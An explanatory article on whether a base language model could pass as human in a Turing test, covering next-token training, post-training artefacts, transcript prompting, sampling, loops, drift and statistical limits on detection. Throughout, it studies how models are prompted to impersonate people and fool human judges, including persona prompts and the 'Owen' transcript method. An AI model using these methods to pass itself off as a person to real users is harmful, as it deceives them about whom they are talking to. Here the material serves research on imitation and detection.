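# Would a base language model pass as human in conversation, and why do base models still show traces of assistant training?

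## What a base model is and how it can hold a conversation

A base model is a language model trained only to continue text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each began as one, and their developers then trained them further to answer requests in the character of a helpful assistant. People rarely use the base model directly. It continues whatever text it is given, such as the start of a recipe or a forum argument, in the same style. If the text is the start of a conversation between two people, it writes what one of them might say next.

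Would someone chatting with a base model take it for a person? They might, because the model has learned mostly from text that people wrote and hasn't been trained in the habits that give chatbots away. But it hasn't been trained to stay on topic either, which could make it less convincing. A second question is why some newer base models call themselves AI language models, decline requests or answer in neat lists, although they have had no separate training as assistants.

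### Predicting the next token

The text consists of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or emojis. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, define a language model of this kind as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). For any sequence of n tokens (the context), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

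Developers produce this distribution by pretraining the model on a huge body of text. At every position in the text, the training procedure computes a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives a penalty of 3.00. The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average penalty. Sebastian Raschka, the author of a textbook on building language models, explains that every token is the right answer for the tokens before it, so the text supplies its own labels and nobody has to add them.

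The average penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) apply this to conversation in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, concluding that with enough representative data, the model's distribution over next remarks approaches that of the people who wrote the data. Much of the case for base models as imitators rests on this argument. But it applies to whatever the training text contains, so if chatbots wrote part of that text, the model is also trained to continue chatbot writing.

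To generate text, software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the context, computes the next distribution and draws again.

### What post-training adds

A base model may not answer a bare question. Raschka notes that if the prompt looks like the start of a web page or forum thread, the model may continue that text instead. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, gives the example of a model that follows a question with another question, because questions often appear one after another in the training data.

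Post-training refers to the later stages of training that turn a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on selected dialogues in which a user asks something and an assistant answers well. Šekrst puts this data at around 0.6 billion tokens, against 4 trillion in pretraining, or about one token for every 6,700.

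Preference optimisation comes next, and it changes the objective from predicting a writer's likely next words to producing answers that a rater would like. Annotators compare two candidate answers and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well. In direct preference optimisation, they adjust the language model on the pairs of better and worse answers without using a reward model.

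In its February 2026 post *The persona selection model*, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes that pretraining gives a model a large repertoire of characters and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic says it does not know how complete this account is.

Post-training leaves recognisable habits, or "post-training artefacts", such as "As an AI" disclaimers, stock refusals, lists where a sentence would do, and the same politeness towards everyone. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, add polished phrasing, hedging and very regular structure. They had base models and their post-trained counterparts continue the same human-written openings, and screened out garbled base outputs. Pangram, a detector of AI text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of the base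 ones, so it mostly detects the effects of post-training rather than machine text in general. Šekrst traced one artefact, the formula in which a model denies being conscious, by counting how often it appears in training data. It is almost absent from the pretraining text of two open model families but frequent in the small sets of dialogues that developers use for fine-tuning.

Some of these habits are weak evidence on their own, because people also write lists and are polite. A disclaimer about being an AI, in a supposed chat between two friends, is much stronger evidence. The term covers these habits whatever their cause. A base model can pick them up from chatbot transcripts on the web, or from midtraining, a late phase of pretraining in which developers sometimes include instruction-style data.

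### From continuing text to taking turns

A base model can chat if it is given a transcript prompt and wrapped in a small program. The prompt is the beginning of a written conversation between two named people, and it ends with the name of the person whose turn the model is to write.

Take an invented example, in which each slash stands for a line break. A human judge will write as Ruth, and the model will supply Owen. The program starts from "Messages between Ruth and Owen, Tuesday evening / Ruth: did you get the bus in the end / Owen:" and has the model continue. Suppose the model produces this:

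"no I ended up walking, my shoes are ruined / Ruth: oh no, the new ones?? / Owen: yep. forty quid / Ruth: you could have rung me"

Only the words before the first slash are useful. After that, the model writes Ruth's lines as well as Owen's, because in a chat log the line after Owen's is usually Ruth's. The program therefore stops at a line that begins with "Ruth:" and keeps only Owen's remark. The judge sees "no I ended up walking, my shoes are ruined" and types a reply, such as "serves you right for not checking the app". The program adds that reply to the transcript after the label "Ruth:", writes "Owen:" on a new line, and feeds the whole text back to the model. Each turn repeats these steps with a longer transcript. The model keeps no memory between turns in this set-up, so anything Owen is to remember has to be in the transcript.

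An instruction-tuned model's output doesn't have to be cut off this way. Its developers trained it on conversations in a fixed format, and it ends each reply with a special end-of-message token, according to a chapter published by Manning. A base model may have learned to mark the end of a document, but that doesn't show where each turn ends, because one document can contain many turns.

Real outputs are similar to the invented one but clumsier. Thomas (2025), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 24*, gave several base models a transcript in which a user asks a "very intelligent" bot for a synonym for "bright". The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, produced only the two speakers' labels, alternating. Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a much newer model from Alibaba, gave a passable answer. It then wrote the user's next line, which repeated the question, and answered it in the same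 words.

Kang and colleagues applied this method to thousands of dialogues. They gave their base models only the conversation so far and the label of the next speaker, with no instructions. Generation stopped at strings that mark a new turn, and the researchers trimmed any output that still continued into later turns. They also discarded empty outputs, which is harmless in a comparison of texts. In a live chat, the judge would see a blank line, so the program would have to generate another reply.

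The labels in a prompt strongly influence which kind of speaker a base model imitates. Kang and colleagues' prompts for Reddit, the discussion site, included a thread title and usernames, so the natural continuation was a Reddit user's comment. When the labels are "Human" and "Assistant", the natural continuation is an assistant's reply, and *The persona selection model* describes such prompts as the traditional way to get a rudimentary assistant out of a base model. One early version put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the real one. A base model that sounds like an assistant is therefore puzzling only when the prompt presents it as someone else, such as Owen.

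It is also easy to be wrong about which kind of model you are talking to. Thomas once got good conversations out of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with a transcript prompt and mistook it for a base model, though it had already had instruction training.

### How the next word is drawn

The same model can seem dull or unhinged depending on how the program draws tokens from the distribution. Suppose Owen's reply has reached "no I ended up". The table uses invented numbers and whole words instead of tokens, and the column for temperature 1 gives the model's own probabilities.

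| Next word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walking | 50% | 72.8% | 35.1% | 54.9% |
| getting | 25% | 18.2% | 24.8% | 27.5% |
| staying | 16% | 7.5% | 19.9% | 17.6% |
| cycling | 7% | 1.4% | 13.1% | 0% |
| purple | 2% | 0.1% | 7.0% | 0% |

To apply a temperature, T, the program raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the likely words, and one above 1 shifts it toward the unlikely ones. Truncated sampling instead removes the least likely words. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to at least p, here 0.9, then drops the rest and rescales. Top-k, a simpler version, keeps a fixed number of the most likely words.

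Even a small tail of unlikely words matters over a whole reply. If every word of a twenty-word reply carried a 2% risk of a "purple", about a third of replies would contain at least one, and one may be enough for a judge to decide that the writer isn't human. Very low temperatures cause the opposite problem by making the output too predictable. Thomas used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and this may partly explain why the Qwen model went round in a circle. *How language models are trained* (University of New Mexico, 2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model, Ministral-3-8B, at temperature 0.1. At that setting "walking" would be chosen 99.9% of the time, so a reader sees the most likely continuation and almost none of the others. Any judgment of whether a base model seems human applies to the model together with its prompt and sampling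 settings.

### What a Turing test measures

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and has to say which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. This test sets no fixed percentage. The often-quoted threshold of 70% correct identifications after five minutes comes from Turing's separate prediction about machines around the year 2000, as Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?*

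Modern tests drop the man and the woman, and a judge instead decides who is human. Whoever answers the judge, human or machine, is called a witness. In the three-party form, the judge talks to one human witness and one machine witness and picks the human. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used this form, with both conversations held at the same time for five minutes. A judge who guesses blindly is right half the time, so a pass rate of 50% means that judges as a group did no better than chance.

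Judges can pick the machine as the human more than 50% of the time. GPT-4.5, with a persona prompt telling it what kind of person to play, was picked 73% of the time. Kang and colleagues object that judges who pick the machine that often can tell the two apart quite well but label them wrongly. Real people vary, and some of what they write sounds odd, so a machine that always gave the most human-sounding reply would be picked more often than they are. Kang and colleagues grant that the result is fair if the aim is only to fool a judge. If the aim is text indistinguishable from human text, the target is 50%, and a rate above or below that shows a difference.

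In the two-party form, the judge talks to one witness and decides whether it is human or a machine. The machine's pass rate is the share of its games in which the judge decides it is human. This rate depends on how ready judges are to call anyone human, so it should be compared with the rate for real people rather than with 50%. In Jones and Bergen (2024), *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, GPT-4 passed in 54% of games, which is not significantly different from 50%. Real people passed in 67%, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, passed in 22%. If half of all witnesses are human, judges are right in (H + 1 − M)/2 of games, where H is the human pass rate and M is the machine's. With the figures for people and GPT-4, that is 56.5%. Judges do no better than chance only if the machine passes at least as often as people do.

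When judges really do no better than chance, the machine's text may match human text too closely to leave any signs, or the judges may miss signs that are there. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Beyond pass or fail*. They paired people's written answers to short stories about deception and irony with answers by GPT-5. A simple statistical model using features such as typos and punctuation identified the source with 92.5% accuracy. Human judges asked to pick out the human answer scored 0.27 on a sensitivity scale where zero is guessing. These numbers do not carry over to a base model in conversation, because GPT-5 is instruction-tuned and the judges saw single answers. But a base model could also get past human judges while writing text that a classifier can tell from a person's.

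## The case that base models imitate people better than assistants do

During pretraining, a model learns to continue the writing of millions of people. Post-training then teaches it to write like one assistant, which could easily make it worse at sounding like a person. Kang and colleagues argue that "virtually all post-training" has this effect. They call a well-calibrated model of people a persona mixture model, and regard base models as the closest existing approximation.

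### A mixture of speakers

Their argument starts with human replies. Let c be the conversation so far, u the next reply, and z everything about the speaker that the text doesn't state, such as mood, beliefs and aims. Kang and colleagues write the distribution of human replies as:

p\*(u | c) = ∫ p\*(u | c, z) p\*(z | c) dz

The asterisk marks the true distribution among people. The term p\*(z | c) is the probability of each kind of speaker given the conversation, and p\*(u | c, z) is the probability that such a speaker gives reply u. The integral sums their product over all possible speakers. To generate a reply this way, you would first pick a speaker who could plausibly be in this conversation, then pick something that speaker might say.

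Here is an invented population with three kinds of speaker and only three possible answers to "how are you".

| Speaker | Share of people | "good thanks, you?" | "knackered" | "living the dream" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 50% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Weary | 30% | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Joking | 20% | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Everyone | 100% | 48% | 35% | 17% |

The bottom row is the mixture. For "good thanks, you?" it is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.48.

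A model that samples from the bottom row gives all three answers as often as people do. If a second model always gives the most common answer, "good thanks, you?", it will repeat that answer in ten out of ten separate chats. Ten real people would all give that answer only about once in 1,500 tries, so anyone who can compare the chats will notice the repetition.

A judge who sees a single reply from each witness may well prefer the second model, which always says "good thanks, you?" Suppose the judge picks whichever witness gave the more common answer, and tosses a coin if the answers match. The judge then picks this model whenever the person says something else (52% of games) and in half of the remaining games, for a pass rate of 76%. The sampling model gets 50% with any judge, because its replies have the same distribution as the person's. Kang and colleagues suspect that this effect is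 behind GPT-4.5's pass rate of 73%. So their argument predicts that a good base model would be hard to tell from people, but not that it would win more games than a well-prompted assistant.

### Why next-token training favours the mixture

The link to training is a short calculation. If people's replies follow p\* and the model's distribution is p_θ, the average penalty is

−Σ p\* ln p_θ = −Σ p\* ln p\* + Σ p\* ln(p\*/p_θ)

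The first term on the right is the entropy of human replies, which measures how varied they are. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p\*‖p_θ), which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Changing the model doesn't affect the entropy, so lowering the average penalty means lowering the divergence.

In the example, the sampling model's average penalty equals the entropy, 1.02. A model that gives 98% to "good thanks, you?" and 1% to each of the other answers has an average penalty of 2.40. If it gave the other answers no probability, its penalty would be infinite, because people do sometimes say "knackered". This kind of training heavily penalizes a model for ruling out things that people say. Rewarding a model for the answer raters like best does not, and Kang and colleagues cite work finding that it concentrates probability on uniform, assistant-like replies.

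Real training never brings the divergence to zero, so it matters how well a judge could detect a small gap. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, consider any yes-or-no test applied to the k tokens that follow a given opening. The test's advantage is the difference between how often it flags the model's continuations and how often it flags the real ones. If the model's average penalty per token is δ above the minimum possible, their bound implies an advantage of at most √(kδ/2).

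With a δ of 0.01 and a reply of 20 tokens, the advantage is at most 0.32. A judge shown one continuation, equally likely to be real or generated, would be right at most 66% of the time. Longer text gives the judge more evidence at the same error per token, and at 200 tokens the bound reaches 1, so it no longer rules out a perfect judge.

Cao and Vempala's main theorem goes further. If a test has an advantage of α, making the continuations it flags less likely would cut the model's average penalty by at least α²/4k. So if a slightly larger model trained in the same way does hardly any better, no test of limited size can have much of an advantage, even if training never used or identified that test.

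This result strongly supports next-token prediction, but it doesn't show that a model would pass a Turing test. The proof is for recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformers behind today's chatbots, and it assumes training finds the lowest loss possible at a given model size. Its bound on the model's running time grows exponentially with k. The openings also come from the training distribution, whereas a Turing test judge writes half of the conversation and may ask questions that rarely appear in ordinary text.

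### How a speaker takes shape

A person remains the same person for a whole conversation, and the formula reflects this by making the probability of each speaker depend on the conversation so far. In the example, once someone has answered "living the dream", the probability that they are the joking type rises from 20% to 82% (0.14/0.17), and the polite type is ruled out. The next reply should then come mostly from the joking type. A model that instead drew a new speaker from the population at every turn would be polite in one message and sarcastic in the next, even if each message was realistic.

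Kang and colleagues take from *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) the idea that language models learn to make this inference. Andreas tested it on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believed a set of statements, A, another believed a different set, B, and the third believed everything in both, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles, each containing ten statements by one author, without labelling the authors.

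Most of the articles the network generated were internally consistent, even though the encyclopedia contradicted itself. In 31% of them every statement fitted an A author, and in 33% every statement fitted a B author. The other 36% fitted only an author who believed both sets. If the network had mixed statements from the whole encyclopedia, nearly every article would have been in that last group. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state halfway through an article with 98% accuracy.

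Andreas describes further evidence from larger models, in an experiment using questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were truthful. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", the figure rose to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories brought it below 20%. The prompts changed what sort of person was likely to be answering, but none contained information about the questions themselves.

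Andreas does not claim that language models are humanlike in general. Real models infer the speaker less reliably than the toy model does, and some of their texts contain contradictions within a few sentences. The speaker also emerges gradually rather than being fixed at the start, because each sampled token adds a little information about who is speaking and later tokens have to fit it. A single odd word early in a chat can therefore lead the model towards an odd character.

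### The simulator view

The pseudonymous writer janus reached a similar position in *Simulators* (2022), which is about AI safety. Many people in that field had assumed that a powerful AI would be an agent pursuing a goal, but a model trained only on prediction didn't seem to fit that description. janus compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern everything that happens without being any of the people or objects they govern. The model is the simulator, and the characters in its text are "simulacra". The aims and opinions in the text belong to the characters, and the same model will just as readily produce a character who disagrees.

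On this view, conversation is one more thing for a model to simulate. In *Simulators*, janus writes that if prediction kept improving towards its limit, you could talk to the model and "it would pass the Turing test", but sets aside whether current methods can reach that limit. The essay also quotes a 2019 post about GPT-2 by a writer called Gurkenglas, which suggested having a model generate half of a Turing test transcript while a human judge supplied the other half.

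According to the same essay, characters in a simulated text are temporary and can disappear when the scene changes. This is a weakness in imitating people because, unlike a human witness, a base model can turn into someone else halfway through a chat if the text so far makes a change of scene likely.

janus published the essay in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Alexander, in *Janus' Simulators*, applies the idea to what came next: the trained model "only ever simulates one character", the helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Kang and colleagues make the same point with their formula. Developers want an assistant to be predictable and to have one consistent voice, so after post-training the personality part of z hardly depends on the conversation. The model still adapts to the topic and to what the user wants. It has lost much of its ability to become whoever the text suggests.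 Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) state the broader conclusion in the title of their paper, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, and Kang and colleagues' own comparisons on five collections of dialogue mostly agree.

"One character" is too strong if taken literally, because a prompt can clearly change how an assistant comes across. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, gave GPT-4 many different persona prompts, and its pass rate ranged from 6% to 50%. A more defensible claim is that some of the assistant's manner remains beneath the persona, and that a base model has less of that manner.

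### The proposal to test a base model

Jones and Bergen also looked at why judges decided a witness was a machine. Judges mostly mentioned linguistic style (35% of reasons) or social and emotional traits (27%), such as being generic or having no personality. Few mentioned gaps in knowledge or reasoning. Bergen later said in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, since "the real issue isn't raw brainpower".

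Jones and Bergen suggested in 2023 that a model's replies may be typical of people overall without resembling any individual's, because models learn to produce likely text and developers fine-tune them to avoid controversial opinions. They proposed that future work use models without reinforcement learning, to find out whether that training makes models easier to recognise as AI.

In 2024 a commenter on the forum LessWrong proposed a more definite plan, which was to prompt a base model with a transcript, introduced as a Turing test conversation in which both participants were human. The commenter argued that GPT-4 had failed because of its style, not a lack of intelligence, and that this was unsurprising in a model trained to be an eager assistant. Such a model can't always drop the assistant style when told to, the commenter said, and the training had probably damaged its ability to vary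 its style at all. The commenter suggested using Llama 3.1, which Meta had just released and which seemed to be the strongest publicly available base model. Others in the discussion were doubtful, and one thought that any motivated judge would catch the models of the time, even without their safety training.

The proposal is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Judges' reasons show how they identified GPT-4 when it was following persona prompts, and some judges complained that it was too informal, which the prompt may have caused. If a base model didn't show those signs, judges might start to notice others. The suggested introduction could also backfire because, by the mixture argument, it makes the model continue the kind of text that usually contains the words "Turing test", and much of that text is about machines. A transcript like Ruth and Owen's, which doesn't mention a test,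 avoids this problem.

### What the argument assumes

Kang and colleagues state their conclusion for an ideal case, with representative data and training that has converged. They also assume that people, not chatbots, wrote the vast majority of the text. For a Turing test, representative data would have to resemble live chat between strangers. But they say that most dialogue in training data is short or asynchronous, with replies minutes or days apart, and that web text reflects the habits of those who write on the web. A model could match such data perfectly and still write messages in a live chat that sound like forum posts.

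More training can't always make up for having to produce text from left to right. Cao and Vempala give the example of a sentence that states a large number and then its prime factors. A writer can choose the primes first and multiply them, but a model working from left to right must write the product and then factor it, which it may be unable to do even though the answer is easy to check. Few people would ask for prime factors in a chat, but the same difficulty could arise with a joke or a story whose writer knew the ending first.

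The argument also requires a context that identifies one speaker, and a few demographic traits don't do that. Suppose a prompt describes Owen as a 34-year-old nurse from Leeds. Thousands of people fit this description. If a judge could ask about twenty independent yes-or-no facts and the prompt settled three of them, 131,072 combinations of answers would remain. Owen might have a dog in one run and be allergic to dogs in another. Kang and colleagues don't count this as an error, because each run has produced a different person who fits the prompt.

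It becomes an error if both people appear in the same chat. Once Owen has mentioned a dog, his later replies have to be consistent with having one. To imitate a particular person, Kang and colleagues recommend a long life story or samples of that person's own conversation, either of which narrows the possibilities far more than a list of traits. A witness in a Turing test has an easier task because the judge has never met Owen. The model can play any nurse from Leeds, as long as he is still the same person five minutes later.

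## The case that a base model would be found out

A judge reads only one conversation, and a single message that no person would send may be enough to identify the model. The mixture argument is about averages, so it doesn't rule out such messages, and a base model has had no later training to remove them. Researchers have documented several faults that could produce them, and even if each fault is rare, the chance that at least one appears grows with every message.

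### Loops

The best-known fault is repetition. For *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues gave GPT-2 the openings of web documents and had it write 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens each. They counted a continuation as stuck if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. They also measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average penalty per token, so predictable text scores low.

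| How the program chose tokens | Stuck in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most likely token | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Full distribution | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Human text | 0.28% | 12.38 |

Sampling from the full distribution got rid of the loops but often produced nonsense. One continuation of a news story about stranded whales mentioned a nonexistent animal called the "umidauda". Top-p sampling came close to human text on both measures.

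Holtzman and colleagues also found that a phrase usually becomes more likely each time it is repeated. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, show how this can make a loop impossible to leave under top-p sampling, the same setting that prevents nonsense. Once the loop's next token alone reaches a probability of 0.9, top-p sampling at 0.9 drops every alternative and the loop has to continue. Sampling from the full distribution always leaves some chance of escape. When Chen and Wang repeated test phrases up to 200 times in the contexts of eleven instruction-tuned models, between 71% and 100% of the phrases became impossible to leave under top-p 0.9.

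Software can counter this by lowering the probability of tokens that would extend a repeated passage. DRY, a widely used method, restarts its count of repeated tokens at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks to avoid spoiling the formatting. This limits its penalty on phrases with only a few tokens between those marks. All 199 loops that DRY failed to stop in Chen and Wang's free-generation tests had at most seven tokens between marks. Each turn in a chat transcript has a name, a colon and often a very short line, so DRY may do little to prevent loops there.

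Loops do have less chance to develop in a live chat than in these tests, because the program stops Owen at the end of his turn and the judge then writes something new. A loop would have to fit inside one message, or Owen would have to send the same reply to several different remarks.

Holtzman and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem, because people avoid stating the obvious, so real text is rarely the most probable text. Since then, looping has become less severe as models have grown and instruction-tuning data has improved, according to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025). It has returned in reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes repetition as a fallback for models when the next token is uncertain, and says larger models more often make something up instead. In a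 casual chat, an invented detail about Owen's weekend would be much harder to spot than a repeated phrase.

Models still get stuck in loops, however. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), 6.8% of texts generated from nearly empty prompts contained degenerate passages, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models. A chat transcript gives a model much more context than those prompts. Chen and Wang's instruction-tuned models looped in 0% to 7% of generations from prose prompts, but more often when the prompt asked for structured text.

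A model's family may matter more than its size in whether it gets stuck repeating itself. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) started 17 pretrained models from random pairs of tokens and always took the most likely next token. Pythia models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters all tended to get stuck on a single token, while GPT-Neo models from 125 million to 2.7 billion did not, although both families were trained on the same text. This is weak evidence about chat, because the models saw only two tokens at a time, and adding nine tokens of context can change the result.

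### Errors that feed on themselves

During pretraining, a model predicts each token from real text. In a chat, it also has to predict from its own earlier messages. If one of them contains something odd, the context no longer resembles the training text, so the next prediction is likely to be worse and the next message may be even odder.

In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured this drift in GPT-2. The model's perplexity, which can be read as the number of plausible choices for the next word, was 23.7 on real text. The equivalent figure for its own long continuations was 61.2.

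Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found the same drift in much newer base models with up to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 tokens of a human-written passage and let it write up to 1,024 more. The models' average penalty on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the passage went on, but the entropy of their predictions kept rising when they continued from their own text.

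Their explanation is that rare tokens make the model's later predictions less certain. Suppose a fraction q of sampled tokens appeared only once in the training data, and each one raises the entropy of the model's later predictions by C. After t tokens, the expected entropy has risen by about qtC. More training data reduces q, but only slowly, because it also adds new rare words. If the r-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/r^α, then q shrinks in proportion to m^(1/α − 1), where m is the amount of data. For the stories they used, α was 1.114, so ten times as much data would reduce q by only 21%. For computer code, α was 1.5 and the reduction would be 54%.

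Their measurements roughly agreed. In the newer model families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, making a model ten times larger reduced the drift by about a quarter for prose and by more than half for code. In the older families, size made almost no difference for prose. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families do better because of midtraining on selected, less varied text. If so, the training that makes base models steadier could also make them worse at imitating people, since midtraining is one of the ways instruction-style data gets into them.

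The worst results are easy to recognise. One high-entropy excerpt from Qwen2.5-14B contains the phrase "Kiwi tossed with autoimmune syrups", and another is a jumble of symbols and broken web code. The low-entropy excerpts include a long numbered list of tropical storms and a passage copied from Wikipedia. Cao and colleagues took these examples from the extremes, and most of the text in between was good.

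Drift should be milder in a chat, because each message is short and the judge keeps adding human text to the context. Lowering the temperature slightly also brings the entropy back down, but the model then fits human text less well and loses some of the variety that was supposed to be a base model's advantage. Instruction tuning usually involves the same tradeoff. Cao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a procedure could remove the drift without this tradeoff, but it is too slow to use.

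### Losing track of the speaker

Kang and colleagues favour base models for simulating people, but acknowledge that these models occasionally give out-of-place replies and can lose track of a speaker's long-term intentions. Suppose Owen starts a chat hoping to borrow Ruth's car and hints at it in his second message. Fifteen messages later, the hint is a small part of a transcript that is mostly about buses and shoes. An ideal model would still give the hint the right weight, but a real one may continue as if Owen had never wanted the car, because most of the dialogue in its training data was too short to teach it to keep track of such hints well.

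*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama base models fine-tuned on people's messages to chatbots were better at playing a user than GPT-4o, an assistant model prompted to play one. In one test, the simulated user asked a chatbot a question, and the chatbot said it wasn't sure and suggested another topic. The fine-tuned models stuck to the original question about 94% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. In a second test, the chatbot asked the user for the answer. The fine-tuned models avoided slipping into the assistant's role at least 91% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-4o.

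Those results are for fine-tuned models, and each test involved just one awkward moment. A model with a 94% chance of getting through each such moment would get through all of ten only 54% of the time, if the chances were independent. But people also change the subject and forget what they wanted, and Naous and colleagues describe real users as often inconsistent. So losing interest in the car wouldn't expose Owen, though denying that he had ever mentioned it might.

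The model can also continue the conversation in the wrong genre. Chat transcripts appear in novels, news stories and court records, so the text after Owen's name could turn into a stage direction or a comment on the conversation. A judge could make this more likely by asking "are you a bot?", because transcripts containing that question may often come from articles about chatbots.

How well a base model fits a genre can vary a lot. Naous and colleagues measured perplexity, where lower is better, on people's messages to chatbots that had been kept out of fine-tuning. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model scored 90, its instruction-tuned version 40, and the base model fine-tuned on similar messages 15. This conflicts with the mixture argument's prediction that the base model should fit human messages better than the instruction-tuned version does. Prompt format may explain part of the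 result, since Kang and colleagues used plain transcripts and found that base models gave people's messages high probability.

Kang and colleagues propose a "tandem" system to filter out stray replies. The base model writes several candidates, and an instruction-tuned model picks one without rewriting it. This should remove many of the worst messages, but the witness is then no longer a base model alone.

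### Knowing too much for the part

A base model has learned from Wikipedia and many textbooks, and it can't easily set that knowledge aside to play someone who hasn't read them. Kang and colleagues call the missing quality "nescience", a realistic lack of knowledge. They say models also have trouble imitating the wrong methods a person would use to attempt a problem. Base models reproduce many common human mistakes, but usually less often than people do.

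A judge could exploit this with a short quiz. Suppose 20% of people could answer each of five obscure questions, and the model playing Owen answers each correctly 60% of the time. If the answers are independent, a person gets all five right 0.03% of the time and the model 7.8% of the time, so the model is 243 times as likely to get a perfect score. The real evidence would be weaker, because people who know one obscure fact tend to know others, and Owen might be good at quizzes.

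Larger models generally know more, which may make this fault worse. Kang and colleagues are exploring a remedy in which the supervising model estimates how likely someone with Owen's background is to know a fact. It would accept the answer with that probability and otherwise have the base model try again without the fact. But excess knowledge gives a witness away only if the judge tests for it, and the judges in Jones and Bergen's 2023 study relied mostly on style and social manner.

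### Why a close match per token is not enough

Suppose a base model has a 3% chance of making a glaring slip in each turn, and its messages are otherwise distributed exactly like a person's. The chance of at least one slip in 20 turns is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

Next-token training would barely penalize this fault, because it computes the penalty on human text, where these slips never occur. The slips raise the penalty only by taking 3% of the probability away from human messages. The increase is −ln 0.97, or 0.03 nats per message (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). For messages of 20 tokens, that is 0.0015 nats per token. Training therefore penalizes a model far less for saying things that people never would than for ruling out things that they do say.

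How well could a judge do with perfect knowledge of how often people and the model produce every possible text? Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, works this out for a single text that is equally likely to come from either source. The best rule is to choose whichever source is more likely to produce that text, and the chance of being right is

½(1 + TV), where TV = ½ Σ |P_human − P_model|

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. In the example with slips, TV is 0.46, so the best judge is right 73% of the time. In the earlier "how are you" example, the model says "good thanks, you?" 98% of the time, and its TV from people is 0.5. The best judge would call that answer a machine's and be right 75% of the time overall.

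Nobody can compute TV for whole conversations, but it is the largest advantage any test can have, so the earlier bound on a test's advantage also applies to TV. That bound comes from Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), which *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) applies to human and AI text. KL is the error per token multiplied by the number of tokens. The table uses an error of 0.02 nats per token, twice the value assumed earlier, and counts only the witness's tokens.

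| Tokens from the witness | KL | Upper limit on TV | Best judge is right at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 61% |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 72% |
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 85% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 200 | 4.0 | none (formula gives 1.41) | 100% |

After five tokens, barely enough for a greeting, the best judge might beat chance by 11 percentage points. By 200 tokens, or about ten short messages, the bound no longer limits how well the judge could do. A small error per token therefore can't guarantee that the judge will fail, though this doesn't prove that a judge would succeed. Braverman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019 and showed that their worst-case bound on drift could not be improved.

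The real error may also be much larger than 0.02. In Naous and colleagues' test, fine-tuning reduced the average penalty on people's messages from 4.50 nats per token (the logarithm of 90) to 2.70. The original base model was therefore at least 1.8 nats per token above the minimum on that text, though the same doubt about prompt format applies. With an error that large, the bound is useless by the second token.

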